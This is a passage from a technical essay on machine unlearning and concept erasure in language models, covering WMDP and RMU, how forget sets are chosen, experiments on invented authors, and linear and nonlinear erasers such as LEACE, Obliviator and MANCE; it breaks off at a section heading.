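If the knowledge had not returned, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.05/0.10, which would halve the odds of mismatch. So the experiment is worth running, but mainly because the knowledge might not return, even though that result is less likely. To support mismatch strongly, we need an observation that a weak method would rarely produce. For example, an observation with probability 0.6 under mismatch and 0.1 under a weak method would multiply the odds of mismatch by six.

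### Reach and edge

The pattern of changes is a better candidate for evidence about concept boundaries than recovery alone. If a model shares our boundary around baking, then what it has learned about baking has something in common that its knowledge of neighbouring topics lacks. We can then test two predictions, that training that changes what the model knows about one part of baking also affects the other parts, and that it leaves neighbouring topics unchanged.

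To run it, researchers could divide the category into a part $P$ that they train on and a part $Q$ that they hold out, and choose some neighbours $N$ just outside the category. If $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy on each group, then

$$\text{reach} = \frac{\Delta_Q}{\Delta_P}, \qquad \text{spill} = \frac{\Delta_N}{\Delta_P}.$$

If a model shares the human boundary, reach should be high and spill low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unlearning cake lowers a model's accuracy on cake by 40 points, on bread by 32 and on ice cream by 4. Reach is then 0.8 and spill is 0.1, as we would expect if the model had a category of baking. Now suppose that accuracy falls by 4 points on bread and by 32 on ice cream. This model seems to group cake with other sweet things, and we would not expect that result just because the method was weak. When both reach and spill are low, the method may be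 weak or the examples too narrow, and when both are high, the method may remove too much or the subjects may depend on one another.

Researchers could also run the test in reverse by removing all three subjects, retraining the model on cake, and checking whether bread or ice cream comes back. They would need to subtract any gains from the same retraining in a control model that never learned any of the three subjects.

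The choice of neighbours matters because differences in vocabulary, difficulty or frequency in the training data might explain the result. Ice cream should therefore be about as similar to cake as bread is in all three. It must also be absent from the retain set. If the model is trained to keep ice cream while cake is removed, the researchers have supplied the human boundary, and the result is hardly evidence that the model already had it. The test suits only knowledge that members of a category have in common, so there is no reason to expect that forgetting one stranger's birth year would affect another's.

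Researchers could, in principle, avoid unlearning methods altogether. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a quantity called cross-influence, which is the difference that training on example $i$ makes to the chance of predicting example $j$ correctly:

$$\Pr[f(x_j)=y_j \mid D] - \Pr[f(x_j)=y_j \mid D \setminus \{x_i\}]$$

Here $f$ is a model trained on the data after the bar, and the probability is over the randomness of training. We can also replace $x_i$ with a group of examples. If the model's knowledge has the same boundary as the human category, cross-influence should be high between parts of the category and low across its edge. This comparison doesn't use a removal method, so a weak one can't distort it. But it needs many training runs, which makes it impractical for large models.

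One result hints that unlearning can extend across at least one human category. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study in which a model that unlearned the steps for theft could also unlearn the steps for making a bomb. The two have little in common except that people disapprove of them. They suggest seeing this as unlearning the ability to respond in a harmful manner. That ability is different from knowing how to make a bomb, and the model may still have that knowledge.

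### From a clean removal to a real unit

Suppose instead that a removal erases C and leaves everything else intact. This may not show that C was a unit. Psychologists have argued for decades about a very similar inference, from what brain-injured patients can no longer do to how the healthy mind is organised.

A single selective loss doesn't show that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run, because running demands more of the same knee. To rule out this kind of explanation, psychologists look for a double dissociation, a pair of patients with opposite losses. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes a famous pair. After surgery, HM had a normal short-term memory but could not commit new events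 to long-term memory. KF learned new material normally but, when given two digits, could recall only the first. The leading theory had been that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory, and KF's case shifted support towards a theory with a separate route into long-term storage.

Davies argues that this is an inference to the best explanation, and that a double dissociation has never guaranteed separate modules. It also relies on an assumption called subtractivity, that an injury can remove or impair components of the mind but cannot add new ones. Unlearning violates this assumption quite easily, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of the effect of representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU, comes from noise that the altered model injects when it detects hazardous text. A loss that looks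 like a clean cut could therefore come from an added mechanism that recognises the topic and disrupts the answer. (This would at least suggest that the model can sort hazardous text from the rest.)

The knee problem applies to unlearning too. Advanced virology is rarer in training data than school biology, and probably harder to learn. In Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), small networks with simulated damage lost rare and irregular items before common and regular ones, even when the damage was random. So a method that harmed a language model indiscriminately could seem to remove virology selectively. A fairer test would remove virology from one copy of the model and an equally difficult neighbouring subject from another, then check whether each copy beats the other on the subject it kept.

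Even a real double dissociation can arise without a module for either category. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) studied a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned only 40 words, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones. These richer meanings relied more on a set of "clean-up" connections, while abstract words relied more on the connections from the letters. Cutting connections from the letters mainly harmed abstract words, and cutting the clean-up connections mainly harmed concrete ones. A psychologist who saw only the errors might have concluded that the network had one module for each kind of word.

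Bullinaria replies that the two sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the disagreement is only about whether to call them modules. That seems fair about the word "module", but neither site was devoted to a category. The division between the sites depended on how many features a word had, which happened to match a distinction that people draw. *Commentary on Thomas* similarly objects to inferring modules from double dissociations between "experimenter-defined categories". An unlearning target such as hazardous virology is also such a category, and a model might unlearn it cleanly because text about it is rare or written in an unusual style.

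Chance can produce the same pattern. Malharin and colleagues simplified Plaut's design to two sets of units and made 100 damaged copies. When they cut random connections between letters and meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) similarly attributes the apparent double dissociations in its network to the two tails of a bell curve. Bullinaria warns that a single connection can matter so much in a small network that damage produces dissociations in arbitrary directions, which vanish in larger networks. Language models are much larger than these networks, so this is probably less of a problem for them. But someone who tries many unlearning runs and reports the cleanest one could still be reporting an outlier produced by chance.

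An experiment on a computer chip that engineers understand completely offers a warning. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. According to *Communications of the ACM*, 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game when removed.

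Some of those 186 would be *Donkey Kong* transistors by the logic of clean removal. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that one game needs and the others don't. They think lesions could have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A benchmark of virology questions is like a game in that answering them takes a mix of recall, reading and reasoning. If removing some weights makes a model fail only those questions, we have learned which weights it needs for the benchmark. To find out whether those weights store knowledge of virology, we would have to test the model on other tasks that need virology, and on tasks that need the same operations for something else.

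## How a human category becomes a set of examples to forget

A benchmark of virology questions is only a proxy for the subject that people want to remove, and so is the forget set, the text that researchers use to remove it. There are therefore three boundaries: the one people draw around hazardous virology, the one between documents inside and outside the forget set, and the one between what the model has and hasn't learned about viruses.

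It is easy to confuse the knowledge a developer wants to remove with the forget set, which is the set of examples to forget. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, uses "forgetting knowledge" as another name for the forget set. That does little harm when the request concerns a list of photographs, but Bogen and colleagues show why it is harder with a character such as Spiderman. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him, photographs of people in Halloween costumes remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would remove far too much. They see no obvious way to turn such an open-ended aim into a task for an algorithm, but anyone who runs an unlearning experiment has to choose a specific task.

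### From hazardous knowledge to questions and text

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants turned the category of hazardous knowledge into a set of multiple-choice questions. They started from threat models, which set out the steps of an attack. For a biological weapon, these include choosing an agent, building it and testing it. The experts then wrote questions about topics that matter at each step, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The final set has 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

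Questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help an attacker, so Li and colleagues distinguished three levels of hazard. A model should keep general biology, such as what mitochondria do, and should lose anything like a recipe for smallpox. The WMDP questions come from the level between these, which is expert knowledge such as techniques for reconstructing viruses. The idea is that a model without this expert knowledge would also lack much of the more dangerous knowledge that depends on it. The sample therefore deliberately leaves out the most hazardous part of the category it represents.

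Some evidence suggests that the sample works anyway. The experts had withdrawn 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues tested RMU on these questions with only one model, which scored about the same on them as on the published questions, both before and after unlearning.

They then collected text for the unlearning itself. For biology, the forget set consists of the research papers from which the experts had written the questions. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass", had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept only passages that scored at least 9. The boundary of the cybersecurity set therefore depends partly on another neural network's ratings. They did not try to remove the chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to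 general abilities.

Li and colleagues also collected general biology papers as a retain set, leaving out any that matched keywords from the question topics. But their method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, since similar text could teach the model again what it was supposed to forget. So they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP documents and Wikitext in this way. Neither set provides much information about the boundary between hazardous and ordinary virology.

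### What RMU does with the text

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, starts with two copies of the model and trains only one of them. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the representation of a text $x$ at a chosen layer of the copy in training, and $h_0(x)$ the representation in the frozen copy. Let $u$ be a random direction, chosen once at the start, and $c$ a number that sets how far to push. The first part of the loss is an average over the forget set $F$:

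$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

This is small when every forget text produces roughly the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers with little to work with. The second part is an average over the retain set $R$:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

This is small when the representations of the retain texts have hardly moved. Training minimises

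$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give to keeping things as they were. For Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200. They changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

Nothing in this loss refers to viruses, weapons or danger, and the formula would be the same if the forget set were sonnets. An earlier version of the method did refer to the category. For keywords such as "bioterrorism", Li and colleagues took the model's representation of a prompt telling it that it was a novice at the subject, subtracted its representation of a prompt telling it that it was an expert, and pushed the activations in the resulting direction. They later found that the method worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction, chosen without any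 keywords, did just as well.

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64% to 31% on the biology questions and from 44% to 28% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by only one point, although its accuracy on introductory virology fell sharply. Later fine-tuning could restore the cybersecurity knowledge. Accuracy on the chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%. People class all three subjects as "hazardous knowledge", but the forget set did not include chemistry, and the forgetting did not extend to it. We would expect this if the model represents the subjects separately, but it's weak evidence about whether the model also has a concept of hazard, because text about chemistry looks quite different from text about viruses or hacking.

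Li and colleagues also measured activations for the general biology papers that they had left out of training. In Yi-34B, a larger model, activations for the forget papers became very large after about 200 training steps, while those for the general papers stayed roughly the same. Because the loss had not included the general papers, the model must already have represented the two kinds of paper differently. But the general papers contained none of the telltale keywords, so vocabulary alone might have been enough to separate them.

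Whether the model forgets text near the boundary depends on how closely its representations of that text resemble those of the forget and retain texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain" when Wikitext is the retain set. If the model loses introductory virology, that may be because it groups the subject with hazardous virology, or only because nothing in the training penalised the loss.

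### The same category with different samples

If failed removals mainly revealed a model's concepts, it shouldn't matter much which reasonable sample of a category researchers used. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, found that it matters a great deal. They kept the target, the model and the method the same and compared four forget sets for biosecurity:

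- the papers that the WMDP experts had selected;
- textbook-style sentences that GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, wrote after planning subtopics for readers from primary school to PhD level;
- passages that GPT-4o-mini picked out of large general text collections;
- key facts that it listed when given only the name of the subject.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after RMU.

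| Forget set | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Expert-selected papers | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| Textbook-style sentences | 30.9% | 49.2% |
| Filtered passages | 31.7% | 56.7% |
| Listed facts | 45.7% | 71.2% |

Someone who had used only the listed facts as the forget set for Llama-3-8B might have concluded that the model's knowledge of biosecurity could not be separated from its other knowledge. Zhu and colleagues searched for good settings for each forget set and averaged the results from the best three, so one unlucky setting is unlikely to explain the difference between forget sets.

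The choice of sample also affects what else the model loses. Zhu and colleagues tested a cybersecurity set that other researchers had scraped from relevant sources and filtered only roughly. With RMU on Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions to 27%, about the same as the textbook-style set. But accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 2% with the scraped set, and only to 72% with the textbook-style one. The result from the scraped set therefore doesn't show that the model stores hacking and arithmetic together.

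The result of unlearning still depends on the forget set when the loss refers to the concept. The method of Gandikota and colleagues uses the model's own classification of whether text belongs to the unwanted category, yet in Zhu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B scored between 40% and 57% on the biology questions after unlearning with this method, depending on the forget set.

The best sample may not come from the training data. Textbook-style sentences about the Harry Potter novels removed knowledge of Harry Potter better than extracts from the novels did. This makes sense if the aim is to remove what the model knows about the story, but it conflicts with defining the forget set as the training data from which the model learned it. The forget sets also differed in style and variety, however, so the comparisons can't show which had the best boundary.

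### When the request doesn't match what the model knows

With a real subject, it is hard to find out exactly what the model knew before unlearning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, avoided this problem by teaching a model about people who don't exist. They used TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and chose 20 authors as targets. For each target, they made three groups of five facts:

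- facts that the model learned and the request covers;
- facts that the model learned but the request omits;
- facts that the model never learned but the request includes.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ten facts about each target author and on everything about the other 180 authors, then applied gradient ascent to the answers to be forgotten.

A short calculation predicts whether the forgetting will spread. Let $L_D(\theta)$ be the model's average error on a set of facts $D$, and let $g_D$ be its gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises that error fastest. One step of gradient ascent on the forget set $F$, with step size $\eta$, moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_F$. For a small step, the error on $D$ changes by

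$$L_D(\theta + \eta g_F) - L_D(\theta) \approx \eta\, g_F \cdot g_D.$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters and $g_F$ is $(3, 1)$. If another set of facts has the gradient $(2, 1)$, the dot product is 7, and a step of size 0.01 raises that set's error by about 0.07. If the gradient is $(-1, 3)$, the dot product is zero and the step leaves the set's error almost unchanged. Forgetting spreads to the extent that facts depend on the same parameters in the same way, whether or not people would put them in one category. The formula only approximates the effect of a single step, so Kim and colleagues recalculated it throughout unlearning and also measured the model's answers directly.

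They first requested that the model forget only the first group of facts. The model's average probability for the correct answers started above 0.99. After 60 steps, it had fallen to 0.31 for the requested facts, 0.62 for the omitted facts about the same people, and 0.66 for facts about other invented authors. By the earlier definitions, reach within a person was about 0.54 and spill to other people was about 0.49. Little of the damage to the omitted facts was therefore specific to the people they described.

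If the model had stored each author's facts as a unit, reach should have been much higher than spill. But it could have represented each author clearly while storing each fact about them separately.

Kim and colleagues then expanded the request to include the facts that the model had never learned. The score for the requested facts it did know ended up at 0.29, much as before, but the score for facts about other authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. The gradient from the unknown facts overlapped far more with the gradient from the facts to be kept. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any specific memory to erase, which meant the updates only disturbed parameters that other answers depended on. Judging by the scores alone, the result would look like entanglement between one author and the rest, even though much of the damage came from asking the model to forget facts it never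 knew.

Their remedy, called CONFS, bases the forget set on what the model says when asked:

1. Prompt the model several times for what it knows about a person.
2. Break its claims into single facts, and ask follow-up questions about details such as when a book came out.
3. Turn each fact into a question and answer.
4. Discard those that the model does not answer consistently.

In a larger TOFU experiment using gradient ascent, CONFS reduced the probability of the targeted answers to 0.37 and kept that of other authors' answers at 0.62. With a forget set from unstructured recall, the probabilities were 0.54 and 0.53. CONFS was still far from exact, as 54% of the facts in its forget set were not among those the researchers had taught the model, compared with 91% for unstructured recall. Forgetting still didn't spread to the facts CONFS missed.

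CONFS helps by listing the facts more completely. We would expect to have to list a category piece by piece if the model's boundaries differed from ours, but also if the category consisted of unrelated facts, as a biography largely does. Kim and colleagues note that knowledge of procedures may need a different treatment, and much of hazardous virology is procedural.

### Whether knowledge follows documents

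In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model learned each fact from a separate question and answer. People usually write several facts about a person in one passage, and this affects which facts unlearning can separate. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same facts about fictitious people from differently arranged text. One model might learn each fact from three short paraphrases, while another learned several facts together from three versions of a paragraph. They then tried to remove the same facts from both models, using gradient ascent and a method that subtracts the parameter changes produced by overtraining on the unwanted facts.

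They scored each attempt by how much other knowledge survived as the target disappeared. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both at about the same rate. When the models had learned the facts separately, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a request covered only single facts from paragraphs, scores were close to 0.5 in all but one of the main comparisons, so the unlearning was hardly selective. It worked better when the request covered whole paragraphs, or when it covered single facts that each had their own sentence within the paragraph.

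In the first comparison, the facts, the people and the request were the same and only the training text differed, so a difference in human categories cannot explain the result. Wu and colleagues suspect that entangled wording makes the model learn the facts in a correlated way. In the formula above, the gradients of the facts to keep and the facts to forget would then overlap.

This suggests that what a model learns from a few texts can be organised by those texts at least as much as by subject. But documents and concepts often overlapped here, because many of the paragraphs were about one person, so a request to forget a whole paragraph could also match a human category. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained on several versions of a biography could encode all the person's facts in the representation of their name. Documents may therefore be one way that a model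 acquires a concept of a person. To test whether knowledge is organised by document or by person, researchers could write paragraphs that each give the birthplaces of ten people, then remove one birthplace and see whether the model loses the other nine or the rest of that person's biography.

Documents in ordinary training data also tend to have subjects. A virology paper mostly contains virology, so if a model's knowledge followed document boundaries, it would partly follow the human category too. A well-known fact appears in thousands of documents, alongside different facts each time, which might weaken its ties to any one document. Another of Wu and colleagues' results fits this idea. When they gave every fact three wordings instead of one, unlearning became more selective overall, but when they gave extra wordings only to the facts they wanted to remove, those facts became harder to remove.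 If the idea is right, knowledge that a model learned from a few specialist papers should follow document boundaries more closely than common knowledge does.

### Invented facts and ordinary knowledge

Both studies taught the models their facts through fine-tuning, so it is unclear how far the results apply to pretraining. Wu and colleagues used the pretraining objective, predicting every next token, in part of their study, and they regard this as indirect support that the results do apply. They did not pretrain a model from scratch because of the cost, and they could not inspect the training data of existing models.

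Kim and colleagues' results give a reason for caution, because before unlearning their model had memorised particular sentences about invented authors, while its knowledge of real authors was less tied to any wording. It assigned the exact reference answers a probability of over 0.99 for invented authors but only 0.06 for real ones. It had still learned about the real authors, since its own answers about them reproduced 89% of the reference wording on average.

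Unlearning also damaged the two kinds of knowledge to different degrees. After 60 steps of the incomplete request, overlap with the reference answers fell from 99% to 64% for the invented authors the model was supposed to remember, but only from 89% to 78% for the real ones. People would count both groups as authors, yet the damage was worse for those the model had learned about in the same fine-tuning run as the targets. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

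Invented facts are useful because researchers know exactly where the model learned them, but because they are invented, they also connect to very little else the model knows. A model can't work out a fictitious author's birthplace from general knowledge, whereas much of what it knows about one virus also applies to others. Experiments with invented facts may therefore exaggerate how closely knowledge follows individual texts and underestimate how far forgetting would spread within a real subject such as virology.

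## Erasing a concept from internal representations

Concept erasure removes some of this uncertainty about targets. Researchers label each input with its value of the concept, such as the gender of a biography's subject, so they can define success exactly. For one kind of success, they can also prove that they have achieved it.

### Linear guardedness

Let $X$ be the representation of a random input and $Z$ its value of the concept. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of $X$, adds a constant, and uses the result to predict $Z$. A loss function measures how bad the prediction is. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best predictor that ignores $X$ and always gives the same answer. (A loss is convex if the loss of an average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.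 Squared error is convex, and so is the loss that researchers normally use to train classifiers.)

Belrose and colleagues proved in the 2023 paper that introduced LEACE that this condition holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. If the averages are equal, we can take any linear predictor and replace its predictions for each class with their average over that class. This cannot raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class's average representation, which is the same for all classes. The result is a constant predictor that does at least as well as the original.

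For the other direction, let $Z_j$ be 1 for inputs in class $j$ and 0 for all others. Its covariance with a coordinate $X_i$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

If the class averages differ, at least one of these covariances, $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)$, is not zero. Ordinary regression of $Z_j$ on $X_i$ alone then lowers the squared error by $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)^2/\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$, so the representation does not guard the concept. The formula also shows that equal averages and zero covariance are the same condition.

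### How LEACE removes the covariance

To guard a concept linearly, then, an eraser only has to bring the covariance to zero. Many edits do this, including one that replaces every vector with zeros, and LEACE is the smallest of them. For a concept with two values, let $\mu$ be the average of $X$, $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, and $c$ the vector of covariances between its coordinates and $Z$. LEACE has four steps:

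1. Centre the vector by subtracting the average, which gives $x-\mu$.
2. Whiten it, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate: $y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$. The covariance with $Z$ is now $v = \Sigma^{-1/2}c$.
3. Project out the direction $v$: $y' = y - v\,\dfrac{v^\top y}{v^\top v}$. The covariance of $y'$ with $Z$ is $v - v = 0$.
4. Undo the whitening and put the average back: $x' = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}y'$.

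Since $\Sigma^{1/2}v = c$, the steps combine into

$$x' = x - c\;\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}.$$

Up to scale, the fraction is the best linear guess at $Z$ from all the coordinates together. LEACE moves each vector along $c$, the direction between the two class averages, by an amount that depends on this guess.

No smaller edit works. From each coordinate, the edit has to subtract a quantity that has the same covariance with $Z$ as the coordinate does. The smallest such quantity is a multiple of the best linear guess at $Z$, because any other component would make it larger without contributing to the covariance. For a concept with $k$ values, the same procedure removes at most $k-1$ directions.

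Earlier methods removed more than LEACE does. INLP, for example, trains a new classifier in each round. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (18 categories such as noun and verb) from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the categories partly readable, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. LEACE also removed linear information about gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, and the accuracy of predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

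The choice of erasure method can change what researchers conclude about a model. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random directions had no measurable effect. The error rose to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that can give the same guarantee but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. More than half of the increase under SAL therefore came from the method, and anyone using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

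### A concept that survives linear erasure

Suppose $Z$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, $s$ is an independent fair sign, and the representation is

$$X = (Z + \text{noise},\; Zs,\; s).$$

The coordinate $Z+\text{noise}$ has a covariance of 1 with $Z$. The other two, $Zs$ and $s$, have zero covariance with $Z$ because each averages zero whichever value $Z$ takes. No two coordinates correlate, so whitening only rescales them, and LEACE deletes $Z+\text{noise}$. No linear predictor of $Z$ can then do better than a constant guess. But a nonlinear predictor can still recover $Z$ without error by multiplying the remaining coordinates, since $s^2 = 1$ and so $Zs \times s = Z$.

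Whether erasure succeeds therefore depends on the class of predictors used to recover the concept, and the rest of the network can compute more than linear predictors can. If the concept is the product of two signs $a$ and $b$, for example, a layer can compute it with four ordinary neurons, as half of $|a+b|-|a-b|$. Even for linear predictors, the guarantee covers average loss but not accuracy. A line drawn by hand to separate the corner where both signs are +1 from the other three would classify three of the four combinations correctly, although training with a convex loss would never find that line.

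The edited vectors still separate the two values of $Z$ perfectly, but in a form that the eraser wasn't designed to remove. This failure is therefore not evidence that the model's boundary is somewhere else.

### How much a perfect eraser can keep

Perfect erasure means that the edited representation $X'$ is statistically independent of $Z$, so that no reader of any kind can learn about $Z$ from it. Mapping every input to the same vector would achieve this, but would destroy everything else as well. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, give an upper limit on what can survive:

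$$I(X';X) \le H(X \mid Z).$$

Here $I(X';X)$ is the information that $X'$ carries about the original representation, and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the original that remains once we know $Z$. The proof is short. Since the eraser computes $X'$ from $X$ alone, also knowing $Z$ adds nothing to what $X$ tells us about $X'$, so

$$I(X';X) = I(X';X,Z) = I(X';Z) + I(X';X\mid Z).$$

Perfect erasure makes $I(X';Z)$ zero, and $I(X';X\mid Z)$ cannot exceed $H(X\mid Z)$.

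In the example above, LEACE leaves two signs, which together hold two bits. Once we know $Z$, only one bit is uncertain, so a perfect eraser can keep at most one bit. An eraser that deletes $Zs$ and keeps $s$ reaches this limit.

An eraser can reach this limit whenever the vectors in each group occur with the same set of frequencies, even if the vectors themselves differ. It can then pair each vector from one group with an equally common vector from the other and map both to the same output. If the vectors for men take two values equally often, while those for women take two values 90% and 10% of the time, no such pairing exists, and a perfect eraser has to lose more information.

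Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible vectors and that no vector occurs in both groups. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the approach to continuous representations, where groups overlap. The eraser applies a different map to each group, so it first has to classify each vector by group, and classification errors leave traces of the concept.

Saillenfest describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could encode the concept cryptographically, and an erasure method that couldn't find the concept could hardly remove it. Like the scrambled concepts discussed earlier, this is unlikely in ordinary networks, so the conjecture bears more on what can be guaranteed than on what usually happens.

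### Erasers for nonlinear readers

The early nonlinear methods used kernels to map each vector into a larger space of nonlinear features, then carried out linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this guards only against readers that are linear in the larger space, so a reader could still use nonlinear patterns there to recover the concept. Their method, Obliviator, minimises HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that adds up how strongly smooth functions of the representation covary with smooth functions of the concept. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead search for a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors, not just the average,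 the same for every value of the concept.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is based on the idea that a network's vectors for real inputs occupy only a small, structured region of the space, so edits that stay in that region should do less damage. The method trains a small network to predict the concept from these vectors, then finds the change to each vector that would most affect the prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby real vectors vary, takes a short step, and repeats. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second quick correction.

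Avitan and colleagues tested concept erasers in 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy), and the other 80 used CelebA, a set of labelled face photographs. In each setting, they limited how far an eraser could reduce accuracy on other concepts, then trained a new nonlinear classifier to detect the erased concept. With a limit of one percentage point, the classifier beat guessing in the language settings by an average of 18.3 points after LEACE, 4.3 after Obliviator and 1.6 after MANCE++. With a limit of three points, it did no better than guessing in 32 of the 39 language settings after MANCE++ and in 13 after Obliviator.

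The controls for each of the 40 CelebA attributes were either the five other attributes that correlate with it most or the five that correlate with it least. The table shows for how many attributes each method produced an edit within the allowed loss.

| Controls | Allowed loss | MANCE++ | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least correlated | 1 point | 39 | 15 |
| Least correlated | 3 points | 40 | 29 |
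| Most correlated | 1 point | 19 | 2 |
| Most correlated | 3 points | 34 | 15 |

Comparing the methods under the same controls shows how much of the apparent entanglement came from the eraser. With highly correlated controls and a loss of three points allowed, 25 attributes seemed inseparable from their neighbours when erased with Obliviator, but only six did with MANCE++. Similarly, for gender in biographies, with a loss of five points in profession accuracy allowed, MANCE++ reduced the reader to guessing on 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator on none. Avitan and colleagues also tested a version that took steps of similar size but could move outside the region of real vectors. It left the reader 6 to 10 points above guessing, which suggests that staying within that region itself matters.

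These results depend on one small reader network, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge, and each CelebA test used only 300 images. Accuracy is also a weak test of erasure for rare attributes. A reader that predicts "not bald" for every face is nearly always right, so a reader that does no better may still have access to some information about baldness.

### When concepts go together in the world

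MANCE++ also did worse when the controls correlated with the target, and some of that loss would occur with any method and any model. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, 90% of the nurses are women, and 90% of the surgeons are men. If an eraser has removed gender perfectly, a classifier that reads only the edited vectors must predict "nurse" at the same rate for women and men. If it predicts "nurse" for half of each group, it is wrong about at least 40% of the women, since 90% of them are nurses, and about at least 40% of the men by the same reasoning. No other proportion does better, so its accuracy on occupation cannot exceed 60%, however the network represents gender and occupation.

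The correlation in this example is 0.8, about as strong as the one in CelebA between wearing lipstick and being female. An eraser that removed sex perfectly from those vectors would also have to remove much of the information about lipstick, even if the model's representations of the two were entirely separate.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) studies how this side effect changes as dependence increases. Its eraser has two networks. An encoder edits the original vector to try to make it independent of the concept, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the edited vector and the correct value of the concept. If the rebuilding is perfect and the edited vector is independent of the concept, the encoder has removed only the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping.

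One experiment used artificial data generated from three hidden numbers and varied how strongly the concept depended on one of them, from not at all to completely. After erasure, a nonlinear probe stayed near chance at recovering the concept at every level of dependence. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the related one became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. Erasure therefore damaged only the information that overlapped with the concept, which is about the best result possible. The data were simple, though, and in a language model it is harder to tell which losses were unavoidable because of the overlap.

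Their results on real biographies show how easy it is to overestimate those losses. They erased gender from BERT's vectors until a classifier could identify it only about 56% of the time, roughly what guessing achieves. With their method, profession accuracy was still about 74%. At the same level of erasure, it was about 56% with the basic version of Obliviator and 61% with a version that was also given the professions to preserve. The vectors and the people were the same in each case, so up to 18 points of the lost accuracy came from the erasure method and weren't a necessary result of removing gender.

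### Reading an erased attribute within a class

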